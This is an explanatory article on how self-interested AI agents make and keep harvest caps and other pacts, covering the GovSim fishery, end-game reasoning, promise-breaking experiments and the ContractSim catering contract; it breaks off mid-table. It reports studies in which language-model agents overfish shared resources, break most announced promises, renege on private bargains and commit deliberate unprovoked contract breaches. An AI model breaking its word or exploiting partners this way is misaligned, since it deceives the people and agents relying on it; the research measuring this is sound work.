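# Agreements such as harvest caps among self-interested AI agents: how they are made, policed and kept

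## What a harvest cap is and why keeping it can be costly

A harvest cap is an agreement among the users of a shared resource that limits how much each of them may take in one round. Fishing quotas are a familiar human example, and AI agents can agree on caps too. A cap is one kind of pact, which is an agreement made before the agents act that limits or prescribes what each of them may do.

The agents are self-interested only in the sense that each is trained or instructed to maximise its own payoff rather than the group's. Some are reinforcement learners, programs that try actions and come to favour those that have earned more reward. Others are language-model agents, in which a large language model has a role, a memory and a set of actions, and chooses an action by producing text.

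*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from computing. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, share one online service that limits how fast it answers requests. An assistant that floods the service gets more done for its user, but if too many do this, the service slows down for everyone. In a similar real case, aggressive crawlers competing to download training data knocked some small code-hosting sites offline.

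This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, although all are better off if all cooperate. Economists call a stock that many can draw on, and that shrinks with what each takes, a common-pool resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) traces the economics of such resources through Schaefer's model of fish stocks (1954), Olson's account of free-riding (1965) and Hardin's essay on the ruin of open-access resources (1968), and credits Turner (1993) with pointing out that artificial agents sharing a limited resource can face the same dilemma. In the simulation in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), learning agents gather apples from patches that never recover once picked bare. Each agent does best by picking fast, although the group does best if its members hold back.

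### The fishery

A simulated lake can show how a cap works. The lake comes from GovSim, a test environment that *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced to study whether language-model agents can manage a shared resource, and that several later papers reuse. Five agents fish the lake for 12 rounds. It starts with 100 fish (tons of fish in the original), which is also the most it can hold. In each round, every agent privately chooses its catch, all the catches are removed at once, and the remaining stock doubles, up to the limit of 100. If the stock falls below 5, the lake collapses permanently.

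Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, writes the same dynamics as one equation. With S(t) for the stock before the harvest in round t, and H(t) for the five catches added together,

S(t+1) = min(100, 2 × max(0, S(t) − H(t))).

The sustainable yield is the largest total harvest that the lake can replace by the next round. To find it, ask for which H the regrown stock is at least as large as the old one: 2(S − H) ≥ S, which gives H ≤ S/2. A full lake therefore yields 50 a round, or 10 for each of five agents, and an agent that takes 10 in all 12 rounds ends with 120 fish. Fishing more lightly than this gains nothing. A total catch of 40 would leave 60 fish, which would double to 120 if the lake had room, and the ceiling wipes out the surplus. (Schaefer's more realistic growth curve has its largest sustainable harvest at half the lake's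 capacity, and here too the best harvest leaves 50 fish in the water to breed.)

So the obvious cap is 10 each. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, confirm by computation that 10 is the best catch for all five to take from a full lake. To show what happens without any restraint, they trained five agents with independent Q-learning, a standard method in which each agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and treats the other agents as part of the environment. From a full lake, these agents asked for 48 fish each on average, which emptied it in one round and left each agent with 20 fish. Measured against that, a cap that everyone keeps is worth 100 fish per agent.

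### What one breach does

A breach is an action that the pact forbids, or a failure to do what it requires. Suppose the five agents have agreed to catch 10 fish each and one of them takes 20 in round 1. (The numbers that follow are new calculations from the stock equation, not results from a paper.) The total catch is 60, so 40 fish remain, and the lake regrows to 80.

If every agent, including the one that breached the cap, now goes back to taking 10 fish, the group keeps taking 50 from a lake that can replace only 40. The stock before each harvest falls from 100 to 80, 60 and then 20. In round 4 the agents try to take 50 fish but only 20 are left, about 4 each, and taking them empties the lake with eight rounds still to play. The original breach removed only ten extra fish, and the rest of the damage comes from agents keeping to a cap that is now too high for the lake.

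The group could instead cut the cap to 8 fish each, which takes 40 fish a round and keeps the stock at 80 to the end. Or it could take only 6 each for one round, which leaves 50 fish and lets the lake refill to 100 by round 3.

| After one agent takes 20 in round 1 | Breaching agent's total | Each other agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| (no breach at all) | 120 | 120 |
| everyone returns to 10 | 44 | 34 |
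| cap falls to 8, stock stays at 80 | 108 | 98 |
| cap falls to 6 for one round, stock returns to 100 | 126 | 116 |

The breach leaves the agent 12 fish worse off if the group responds by holding the stock at 80, and 6 fish better off if the group rebuilds it. Rebuilding is also better for the other four, who end with 116 fish instead of 98. Because punishing the agent would leave them with fewer fish too, an agent considering a breach has some reason to doubt that they will go through with it.

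The level-stock case gives the simplest general formula. Let n agents share the sustainable yield equally, and let one of them take x more than its share. The lake then has x fewer fish left to breed, the stock comes back 2x lower, the sustainable yield drops by x, and everyone's share drops by x/n in each later round. If k rounds remain after the breach, the breaching agent has gained x and will lose kx/n, a net gain of

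x(1 − k/n).

This expression is positive whenever k is smaller than n, because the agent keeps all of the extra catch but bears only 1/n of the loss it causes. With five agents and 12 rounds, an agent that breaches once loses fish overall if it does so in rounds 1 to 6, breaks even in round 7 and gains fish from round 8 on. When the expression is positive, it is also the cost of honouring, which is the payoff an agent gives up by keeping the pact instead of breaching it.

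A pact can offset that cost with a sanction, a loss that falls on an agent because it breached. (It can also reward compliance with a side payment, a transfer that depends on what the agents do, or take a deposit beforehand.) Let p be the probability that a breach leads to a fine on the agent responsible, and let f be the fine, counted in fish. An agent that cares only about its expected catch does at least as well by honouring the cap when

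p × f ≥ x(1 − k/n).

If an agent takes an extra catch of 10 and the chance of detection is p = 0.5, the fine has to be at least 20 in the last round, where k = 0. With two rounds still to come, the agent loses 4 of those 10 fish through smaller catches from the thinner lake, so a fine of 12 is enough. With five or more rounds to come, no fine is needed by the formula. A larger extra catch requires a larger fine. An agent that clears out the lake in round 12 while the others take 10 each catches 60, which is 50 extra, and deterring it at the same odds takes a fine of 100.

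The inequality rests on three assumptions: the others comply, the breach happens once, and the group then holds the stock steady. The table shows how much the result depends on the last one. If the group rebuilds the lake, the agent loses only 2x/n in total from an early breach, and deterring even a round-1 breach takes a fine of 12, although such a breach is self-defeating under the formula.

Repeated breaches are worse for the pact than a single one. Suppose one agent takes 10 fish more than its share in every round from 8 to 12, while the others keep lowering their own catch to try to stop the stock from shrinking. The breaching agent catches 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12 fish, and each of the others catches 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. The lake runs out of fish exactly at the end. The breaching agent finishes with 150 fish and each of the others with 100, whereas each of the five would have had 120 if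 everyone had kept the cap.

### Seeing that someone cheated

Fining an agent requires knowing which one overfished. The size of the stock helps partly, because when the lake regrows to a level below its ceiling, anyone can calculate the total catch as S(t) − S(t+1)/2. If the lake goes from 100 fish to 80, the agents caught 60, ten more than the pact allows.

From that, the agents can tell that somebody breached the cap and how badly, but not who. One agent may have taken 20, or two may have taken 15 each. Some breaches leave no trace in the stock. If one agent takes 15 while another takes only 5, the total is still 50 and the lake refills as usual. If the group responds to a shortfall by fining one of the five agents at random, p is 0.2, the fine needed to deter a last-round breach of ten fish rises to 50, and an innocent agent pays it four times out of five.

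How much the agents can see is therefore a design choice, and it varies between experiments. Piatti and colleagues publish every agent's catch after each harvest, so it is immediately clear who broke the cap. The agents that Willis and colleagues study learn only how many of the group cooperated in the previous round. In real fisheries, even less may be visible. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) notes that neither the stock nor the harvesting effort is directly observable in commercial fishing, which would rule out even the backwards calculation.

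### The last round

Round 12 is the last, so a self-interested agent has no future harvest to protect and no reason to leave any fish in the lake. This need not hurt the group. Willis and colleagues note that in their own common-pool game, total welfare is highest when everyone holds back until the final round and then takes as much as possible. The same is true of the lake. If five agents take 10 each for 11 rounds and then split the remaining 100, each finishes with 130, ten more than if they had kept to the cap throughout.

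If every agent knows that the group will empty the lake in round 12, none has a reason to hold back in round 11. A fish left in the water becomes two by the next round, but five agents split those two, so an agent that leaves a fish gets 0.4 of a fish later instead of a whole one now. Every agent therefore takes all it can in round 11, which empties the lake a round earlier. The same reasoning then applies to round 10, and so on back to round 1, when every agent takes all it can and gets 20 fish. Game theorists call this backward induction. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives a short formal proof for a simpler game, in which one agent gives up some of its own payoff to help another. When the last round is known, the only equilibrium consistent with backward induction is never to help.

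(The earlier formula, on which breaching pays only from round 8, escapes this conclusion because it assumes that the others go on complying. Backward induction is what happens when nobody assumes that.)

People don't behave quite like this, and AI agents vary widely. *SODE* (2026) cites experiments going back to 1986 in which human cooperation often collapses towards the end of a game of known length. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) puts human cooperation in the final round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the two-player social dilemma, at roughly 10 to 20 per cent. It also compares 25 language models over ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 but never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round 10, and GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.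 Affonso cautions that the Claude result may reflect a settled preference for cooperating or just a tendency not to reason backwards from the end.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models of up to 32 billion parameters in a contribution game. Even when the final round was announced, the largest model kept giving its usual amount at nearly every setting. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models don't reason backward from the final round, an ability that may appear only in larger models. If so, a cap that small models keep to the end could fail when someone swaps in a more capable model, even if the pact stays the same.

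The effect also appears in the lake itself. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the GovSim fishery for 120 rounds with agents that could not talk to one another. Their prompting method had each agent work out a fair division from the shared situation. The agents kept the lake full for almost the entire game and emptied it at the end. Yuan and colleagues treat the final emptying as correct play, not a failure, and by the arithmetic above they are right, provided the agents start it late enough.

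One way around the problem is to not tell players when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without being told the number of rounds, and cooperation stayed around 90 per cent through the last round. The paper's first version scored this as a departure from equilibrium play, but the second withdrew the comparison because players who don't know when a game will end can have selfish reasons to cooperate.

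### Binding, non-binding and self-enforcing pacts

A pact can be non-binding or binding. Under a non-binding pact, every agent is free to breach, and no consequence follows automatically. For example, five agents might agree in a chat to catch "10 each" but remain free to choose any catch they like. Under a binding pact, a mechanism carries out the terms automatically, or a breach brings a consequence the agent cannot avoid. For example, the lake's software might refuse any request above 10, or deduct a fine from the final score.

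A self-enforcing pact is one that each agent does best to keep, given how the others will respond to a breach. It needs no outside mechanism, so a pact can be both non-binding and self-enforcing. In the lake example, the agents might agree to take 10 each, and to take everything if the stock ever comes back below 100. Suppose the game has no fixed end and continues after each round with probability d. Keeping the cap is then worth 10 + 10d + 10d² + ..., or 10/(1 − d). The best breach yields 60 at once and nothing afterwards, so keeping the cap is at least as good when d is at least 5/6. The threat is believable because an agent that expects the others to empty the lake can do no better than join in. The pact is harsh, though, since a single miscounted catch would destroy the lake for everybody. It also fails if the agents know that the twelfth round is the last, for the reasons above.

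Agents may not find such a pact even when one exists. Bharadwaj and colleagues treated the 12-round limit as a reset rather than an ending, and had their agents weight each future round at 0.9 of the one before. This is mathematically equivalent to a nine-in-ten chance of continuing, which is above the 5/6 threshold. The independent Q-learners still emptied the lake in the first round. Their training gave them no way to propose a cap or to learn that the others had accepted it.

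The first question about any of these agreements is therefore how it is introduced, including who proposes the terms, what counts as accepting them, and whether an agent can refuse. The next is how a breach is discovered, including who can see it, whether they can tell which agent was responsible, and whether they find out in time to respond.

The last consideration is durability under cost, meaning whether the pact held in rounds when an agent could have gained by breaking it. This is hard to establish because a long run of compliance may include no such round. For example, in the method that gives *Kant-Q* its name, each agent learns only from rounds in which all the agents happened to choose the same action, and so learns which catch it would want everyone to take. With a shared schedule for trying out actions during training, these agents took 10 fish each per round, kept the lake full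 for all 12 rounds and caught 120 fish apiece. But their calculations never include what an agent could gain by breaching alone, and Bharadwaj and colleagues say that the method neither detects nor punishes a defector.

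## A fishing limit agreed in conversation

The simplest way to set a harvest cap is to let the agents talk until they agree on one. Piatti and colleagues used this method with the five agents in GovSim. Each round of the game represents a month, and in every round the agents talk freely in ordinary language after seeing one another's catches and before the remaining fish breed.

Any limit has to come out of that conversation. One agent might propose 10 tons each, another might argue for 8, and each takes its memory of the talk into its next choice. The resulting pact is non-binding, and although everyone sees a breach at once, nobody can impose a fine for it. The others can complain, or they can fish harder themselves, which hurts everyone. (Later experiments added sanctions to the same lake.)

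This order also means that the first conversation comes after the first harvest. In month 1 the agents fish with no agreement at all.

### Which models kept the resource alive

Piatti and colleagues tested the leading models of the time in three settings: a fishery, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute. All three follow the same equations. Each model had five runs in each setting, and the table pools these into 15 runs per model. A run survives if the resource lasts all 12 months. An agent that takes its sustainable share every month ends with 120 units.

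| Model | Runs that survived | Average months survived | Average total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight other models | none | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

The ranking at the top is uncertain. GPT-4o's average of 9.3 months has a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 2.2 months, and Claude-3 Opus's interval is wider. The gap between those models and the bottom eight is much too large to be due to chance. Results in the fishery alone were better than the pooled figures, possibly because an agent there has only one quantity to track.

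Four of the bottom eight models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Claude-3 Haiku) finished with 20 units per agent in every run. Their agents emptied the resource in the first harvest, before they had talked, so they had no agreement to break.

### Three ways to overfish

A lake's fish stock can collapse for three different reasons. The agents may never have worked out how many fish the lake can replace, and so what the cap should be. They may have been able to work it out but failed to agree on a cap. Or they may have agreed on one, and then somebody knowingly took more. The right fix depends on the reason, because help with arithmetic won't stop an agent that intends to cheat, and a fine does little for an agent that can't calculate the limit.

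GovSim's scores don't separate these. Its measure of over-usage counts catches above the sustainable threshold, regardless of what the agents agreed. An agent that keeps to an over-generous limit therefore counts as an over-user, while one that agrees to 6 and takes 10 from a full lake does not. The second case could well arise, since Piatti and colleagues noticed that GPT-4-turbo tended to argue for limits lower than the lake required.

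### Working out the cap

The best evidence about how well models calculate in GovSim comes from tests outside the game. Piatti and colleagues gave each model four sets of 150 short problems. In one set the model answered questions about the basic dynamics of the simulation, in another it chose a sustainable harvest with no group to deal with, and in the other two it worked out the sustainable threshold. For one threshold set the model was told that everyone would harvest equally, and for the other it had to form its own view of what the others would do.

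When models fished alone, they chose a sustainable harvest at most 30 per cent of the time. They had no other agents to disagree with or be cheated by, so these failures must have come from planning or arithmetic. Scores on that test accounted for 92 per cent of the variation between models in survival in the full game. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a more capable model is probably better at arithmetic, at persuasion and at following a conversation, and any of these could be what prevents overfishing.

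Piatti and colleagues came closer to an experiment on this point by changing the prompt. They used universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. They added a statement to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than the threshold, and included the threshold's value. Across the models they tried, average survival rose by four months and the average total per agent by 29 units.

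The statement contains both a moral idea and the answer to the calculation. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tried to separate their effects by comparing a wider range of prompts. Prompts with explicit numerical guidance consistently beat abstract ethical ones, and they concluded that most of the benefit came from the numbers. If that is right, the agents in the original experiment lacked numerical guidance more than goodwill.

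Newer models seem to depend less on being told the limit. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) largely reproduced the original results, then added models trained to reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek-R1. These did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Stating the limit in the prompt helped older models a lot, and newer models coped better than older ones when it was only implied. Silverio et al. also found that a distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters (a small model trained to imitate a larger one) could sustain the resource, which undercuts the 2024 paper's claim that only the largest models can.

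Every agent received the same number, so the prompt may also have solved the problem of agreeing. Five agents who each read "10" have a common cap whether or not they discuss it. An experiment that gave the number to only one agent, and left it to persuade the other four, would separate the two effects.

Mixed groups are a rough version of that test. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, put DeepSeek-V3, which sustains the fishery, in the same lake as GPT-4o-mini, which on its own does not. One set-up had four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, and another had two and three. They concluded that strong models can lead weaker ones to behave similarly. This fits the view that a weak model can keep to a limit it could not have worked out itself. The evidence is thin, with only about five runs per set-up, and a weaker model might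 also just copy the catches published each month.

### Settling on a number

To find out how much conversation contributes, Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion phase for the four models that had survived in more than a tenth of their runs. They left out the other models, whose survival rates could hardly fall further. Without discussion, agents overused the resource by 22 per cent. When agents could talk, they settled on limits at or below the sustainable threshold in most conversations.

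So the better models usually could agree, and talking helped. Like the number in the prompt, talking both let agents commit to a common limit and let the one agent that had done the calculation tell the rest. The dialogues don't show which mattered more. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort the utterances, and 54 per cent were negotiation, 45 per cent were information, and the remaining 1 per cent were excuses and threats of punishment. The split is approximate, because a human annotator agreed with the finer labels 72 per cent of the time. When one agent took an unusually large catch, the others showed concern, and that agent usually avoided the subject instead of bargaining for a bigger share.

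Conversation isn't strictly necessary, since Yuan and colleagues' silent agents preserved the lake by each working out the same fair division.

*Draining the Energy Commons* shows how newer models behave without conversation or a shared method. Four copies of one model play households that generate electricity by day and need it at night. They share an energy reserve, which regrows fastest when half full. Each household is instructed to keep its own power supply going, and the prompt includes a warning that heavy use of the reserve can reduce its later supply. The households can't message each other or see what the others have taken, and they don't know that the game lasts 24 rounds.

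The households need 11 kilowatt-hours a night from the reserve between them. When it could replace that much or more, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all looked after it. When it could replace at most 9.17, all three ran it down, and it was effectively empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. They didn't have to be reckless to do this. GPT-5.4-mini's requests over the first 12 rounds averaged only 4 per cent more than the reserve could replace at its best, yet every one of its ten runs ended up empty. A cap of about 2.3 kilowatt-hours each, against a need of 2.75, would have roughly balanced use and regrowth. (That is a new calculation, and it ignores wear on the storage.)

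Selfishness alone doesn't explain the loss. The study computed what purely self-interested households would do if they weighted each round at 0.95 of the one before, and found that they would preserve the reserve. At a weight of 0.90 they would drain it, much as the models did. The models were therefore acting as if they were impatient, at their own expense, since more than 93 per cent of the expensive backup power they had to use came in the second half of the game. (Both benchmarks assume that each household sticks to one fixed policy throughout, so they are only a guide to what a cleverer player would do.)

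The agents in this experiment couldn't deliberately breach an agreement because they had none. The study acknowledges that it can't distinguish among limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve regrows, and a failure to coordinate. Increasing reasoning effort partly tests the first two explanations, and the results were mixed. Gemini's reserve had averaged 46 per cent below the level at which it regrows best, and more reasoning cut that shortfall to 10 per cent, but GPT and Grok did not improve. The experiment had no condition in which the agents could talk, so it can't show whether conversation would have helped them.

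### A newcomer who never agreed

Piatti and colleagues wrote GovSim's ordinary instructions to avoid pushing a model towards either greed or cooperation, but they also ran one test with a selfish agent. They let four GPT-4o agents manage the resource for three months, then added a fifth, which they instructed to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. The fifth agent had no information about what the others had already worked out.

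Survival fell from eight runs in 15 to five, a difference small enough that chance could account for it. The drop in the average total per agent, from 66.0 to 34.8, is harder to attribute to chance. Equality, measured on a scale where 100 means identical totals, fell from 94.4 to 71.7, although some of that drop may be due to the three months of fishing that the newcomer had missed.

The newcomer did not commit a breach as defined here, because it had never accepted a limit. The experiment instead tests whether a group can extend its pact to an outsider by talking, and sometimes it can. In one run the newcomer took a very large share in month 4, the other four discussed this with it, and it caught less in the months that followed. Persuasion succeeded there, but a selfish agent may cut its catch because it now understands that the lake will collapse, not because it accepts the limit the others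 agreed.

### Promises that models did not choose

An experiment can show deliberate breach clearly only if it records both a promise and an action to compare it with. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with six single-round games. Economists use "cheap talk" to mean statements that don't directly affect payoffs and don't bind anyone. The last column of the table averages the rates for all nine models in five-player games.

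| Game | What each agent chooses | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 0 to 5 fish, and nobody gets any if the total exceeds three per agent | 69% |
| El Farol bar | Go out or stay in, where going pays only if fewer than half go | 67% |
| Weakest link | An effort from 0 to 5, with a reward set by the lowest effort in the group | 60% |
| Public goods | A gift of 0 to 5 tokens to a pool that grows by half and is split equally | 54% |
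| Diner's dilemma | A cheap or an expensive dish, with the bill split equally | 52% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Volunteer at a small cost or not, with a large loss for all if nobody does | 41% |

Shi and colleagues wrote the promises themselves and tested every possible combination of announcements. For each combination, they told the model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, instructed it to maximise its own payout, and asked for its real choice. They took the most common of five answers as the model's action and counted a promise as broken if that action differed from the announcement in any way.

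Across all games and group sizes, models broke 56.6 per cent of their promises. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, at 68.2 per cent, and Qwen3-30B the lowest, at 29.4. Most of the rest, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-v3.2, fell between 54 and 67 per cent.

These figures need some care, especially for the fishery, because catching fewer fish than announced also counts as a broken promise, even though it is often sensible. With five agents, the lake collapses if the total catch exceeds 15 fish. Of the 252 possible sets of announcements, 69 add up to more than that (a new count from the rules), so everybody would get nothing if they all kept their word.

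Shi and colleagues therefore sort breaches by their consequences, assuming that everyone else does what they announced. A breach is "win-win" if it raises the agent's payoff and leaves the group no worse off, and "selfish" if it raises the agent's payoff but the group loses. An "altruistic" breach helps the group without raising the agent's payoff, and a "sabotaging" one benefits neither. When a win-win breach was available, models took one 73 per cent of the time on average. The figure was 38 per cent for selfish breaches, 28 per cent for altruistic ones and 19 per cent for sabotaging ones.

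An agent in this fishery gains nothing by wrecking the lake. Suppose all five agents announce 2 fish, for a total of 10. An agent that takes 5 instead raises the total to 13 and gains three fish without reducing the others' catch. If all five had announced 3, the total would already be at the limit of 15, and one extra fish would leave everyone with zero, including the agent that took it. Under the published rules, therefore, no breach can both profit the agent and harm the group, although the paper reports a few such breaches in groups of four. With five agents, GPT-5 broke 78 per cent of its fishing promises. Win-win breaches accounted for 56 of those percentage points and sabotaging breaches for 16. Shi and colleagues attribute the sabotaging breaches mostly to mistakes about the threshold, but the category also includes agents that took less than they had announced when the lake was in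 no danger.

The public goods game is the clearer test of cheating, since every profitable breach harms the other players. With five players, each token in the pool returns 0.3 to every player. A player that promises five tokens and gives none gains 3.5, and each of the other four loses 1.5. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke 83 per cent of these promises at every group size. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke between 42 and 49 per cent, and Qwen3-30B broke none.

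In the weakest-link game, Qwen3-30B stuck to its announcement in about 80 per cent of decisions even though a different choice would have given it a higher payoff without lowering anyone else's. This is weak evidence of honesty, because the model may have been repeating the number in the prompt.

This design largely rules out two of the three explanations for overfishing. The rules state the threshold and the payoffs, so the agents don't have to work out a cap, and they have already made their announcements. That leaves mostly breach, along with some arithmetic mistakes. It is less clear whether the breach is deliberate. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and for most models the majority showed little or no sign that the model had noticed it was breaking its word. However, the prompt had asked for only brief reasoning, and a model can be aware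 of something without writing it down.

The larger doubt is whether an assigned announcement is a promise at all. Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break an imposed commitment would probably break its own as well, but that doesn't obviously follow. The model in their game never proposed anything, received nothing in return for its announcement and will never meet the other players again. An agent fishing the lake that argued for 10 tons each, heard four others agree and expects to face them next month has several more reasons to keep to that limit. The 56.6 per cent is best read as applying only when the announcement itself is all that restrains a model.

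### Promises in the agents' own words

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, let the agents make their own promises. Five agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds, each instructed to maximise its own earnings. Every round, an agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put in a pool, which grows by 60 per cent and is then split equally among the five. An agent gets back only 0.32 of each token it contributes, so keeping a promise to contribute lowers its earnings for that round by 0.68 per token.

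A program extracts the amount an agent promises to give in each public message. It reads stated numbers directly, and a language model converts vaguer statements into rough amounts. The study flags a breach when the actual contribution differs from the promised amount by more than 5 tokens or by more than 25 per cent, so an agent that promises "about 15" and gives 14 isn't counted as breaking its promise.

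Across all the experiments, Qwen Plus made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3 per cent of them, or about 19. According to Seyedin and colleagues, that is roughly ten times the rate of any other model. In groups of only Qwen Plus agents, with public messages and nobody in charge, the agents broke 33.5 per cent of their promises when implied promises were also counted.

Both figures are well below the 56.6 per cent in the one-round games. The comparison is loose, because the models differ and the test for a breach is more lenient, but it suggests that agents are more reliable about promises they made themselves to partners they will meet again. Some agents also gave up a lot to keep their promises. Grok 3 agents gave an average of 0.4 tokens a round when they could not communicate and 19 when they could post public messages. By giving 19, each passed up about 13 tokens a round that it could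 have gained by free-riding on the others, even though no one could have punished it for doing so.

That is better evidence of agents keeping a pact against their own interests than anything in GovSim, since these agents were explicitly told to look after themselves and were tempted to break it in every round. It is also easier to interpret, because a full pool is obviously best for the group, so failures are unlikely to come from miscalculating the target, and the messages record what each agent said it would do. However, each set-up had at most five trials, and the study gives no measure of how much they varied. Cooperation also did not always last. In mixed groups without a manager, Qwen Plus and Grok 3 drifted towards giving nothing by round 20 whenever both were present, although four Claude agents kept a single Qwen Plus agent contributing almost in full to the end.

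Private bargains did much worse. In versions of the game with an elected manager, who can hand out rewards and punishments, candidates privately offered individual voters favours in return for support. Of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could follow from start to finish, the parties fulfilled only 18 per cent. The voter broke 39 per cent and the manager 33 per cent. Even without elections, private messages worked less well than public ones. Across the six models, agents gave something in 92 per cent of decisions with public messages and 70 per cent with private messages only. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less often with private messages (31.5 per cent of decisions) than with no communication (55.5 per cent).

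## A supply contract that nobody enforces

Harvest caps and the promises in the public goods games each set a single number. Commercial agreements set prices, dates and quantities, and sometimes what happens when things go wrong. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes ContractSim, a test environment in which two language-model agents negotiate such an agreement in ordinary English and then carry it out over 11 weeks.

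In the main version, a customer with $200 orders catering and wants at least one pizza, one pasta and one soup in every delivery. The caterer makes these dishes from mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. It starts with no stock and either $20 or $40 in cash. The customer pays in odd weeks and the caterer delivers in even weeks, for six payments and five deliveries, starting and ending with a payment. The customer's payoff is its unspent money plus the value it places on the dishes. The caterer's payoff is its income minus what it spends on ingredients.

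The contract is non-binding. After signing, the two parties can't exchange messages or renegotiate. The customer can't recover money already paid, and neither party is fined for missing a payment or delivery.

The settings differ in how much can go wrong. In the harshest ones, ingredient prices change at random, as little as half of an order may arrive even though the caterer pays for all of it, and up to two units of each leftover ingredient spoil between deliveries. Only the caterer knows the odds of these events.

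### From English to a checklist

The agents have up to 50 rounds to negotiate, and either can walk away. They reach a deal only if the customer accepts the caterer's latest formal contract, which must state the price of each dish, the contents of each delivery and the amount of each payment. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in every pairing, and 159 of 162 negotiations ended in a contract.

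About 15 per cent of the contracts left at least one side expecting to do worse than with no deal. In one of the two high-uncertainty settings, only three of the nine pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average.

To decide whether an agent has broken a contract written in English, somebody has to turn the text into conditions that a program can check. A separate copy of Gemini 3.6 Flash does this by filling in a form with the three prices, the quantities for each delivery and the six payments. It leaves blank anything the text does not state. It also records whether the contract has any of four optional clauses:

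- Substitution lets the caterer replace a missing pizza with two pastas or four soups, once it has delivered the minimum of each dish.
- Rollover lets it make up a small shortfall in the next delivery.
- Deduction lets the customer subtract the value of missing dishes from its next payment.
- Termination lets either side stop for good once the other has committed a breach.

Ordinary code then compares the form with what the agents do each week. Sajja and colleagues checked the 159 final contracts by hand and found every translation accurate. The method suits this narrow kind of contract, but a clause of any fifth type would stay in the text without affecting the scoring. The form does not constrain the agents, unlike the agreements in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), some of which are executable code.

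Bad luck can stop even a careful caterer from delivering, so the definition of compliance allows for some failures. A way of acting complies if there is at least a 95% probability that the whole history of payments and deliveries satisfies the contract.

### What each side can see

Both agents see every payment and every delivery. Because there are only two of them, it is also clear who fell short, which is not always the case when five agents fish one lake.

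The customer can't see the caterer's stock, what its ingredients cost, how much of its own order arrived or how much spoiled. It knows that two pizzas are missing but not whether the caterer couldn't make them or chose not to. A customer that retaliates will therefore sometimes punish the caterer for a shortfall it couldn't avoid.

The timing favours the caterer. It learns in week 1 whether the customer has paid, before it buys any ingredients, while the customer has to pay without knowing whether any food will arrive in week 2.

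### Three reference players

Sajja and colleagues also wrote three programs, which serve both as standards of comparison and as the models' partners.

The complier picks the most profitable plan that has at least a 95 per cent chance of keeping the contract, assuming that its partner keeps it too. The exploiter picks the most profitable response to a partner that complies no matter what, which is to do nothing. If the customer will pay every instalment regardless, the caterer's income is fixed and any money it spends on ingredients is wasted. Likewise, the customer does best by never paying, provided the caterer has enough cash to keep cooking. The conditional complier acts like the complier until it sees its partner break a term, then pays or delivers nothing from that point on.

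In games between the programs, conditional compliance limits what an agent loses to a partner that breaks the contract. Against a caterer that never delivers, a customer that always complies keeps an average of $55 of its $200, while one that complies conditionally keeps $144 because it stops paying soon after the food fails to arrive. A caterer that complies conditionally loses nothing to a customer that never pays.

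The customer is not fully protected, however. The caterer that never delivered still made $56 on average from the conditional complier, while an honest caterer made $49 on the same contracts. The difference could be chance, but early payments can evidently be large enough to make taking the money without delivering about as profitable as doing the work.

### How often the models broke the contract

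For the main test of performance, Sajja and colleagues used 180 contracts produced by a computer search instead of the negotiated ones. These covered six settings, five levels of difficulty and six combinations of clauses, and all allowed termination after a breach. Each model played both roles in all 180 contracts against each of the three programs. Including the games that the programs played against one another, there were 4,860 games. The prompts told the models to maximise their own payoff.

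The table covers games against the conditional complier. An unprovoked breach is one that an agent commits before its partner has committed any.

| Role | Player | Games with an unprovoked breach | Breaches judged deliberate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | $347 |
| Customer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | $356 |
| Customer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | $366 |
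| Customer | Conditional complier | 0% | n/a | $344 |
| Caterer | Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 89% | $54 |
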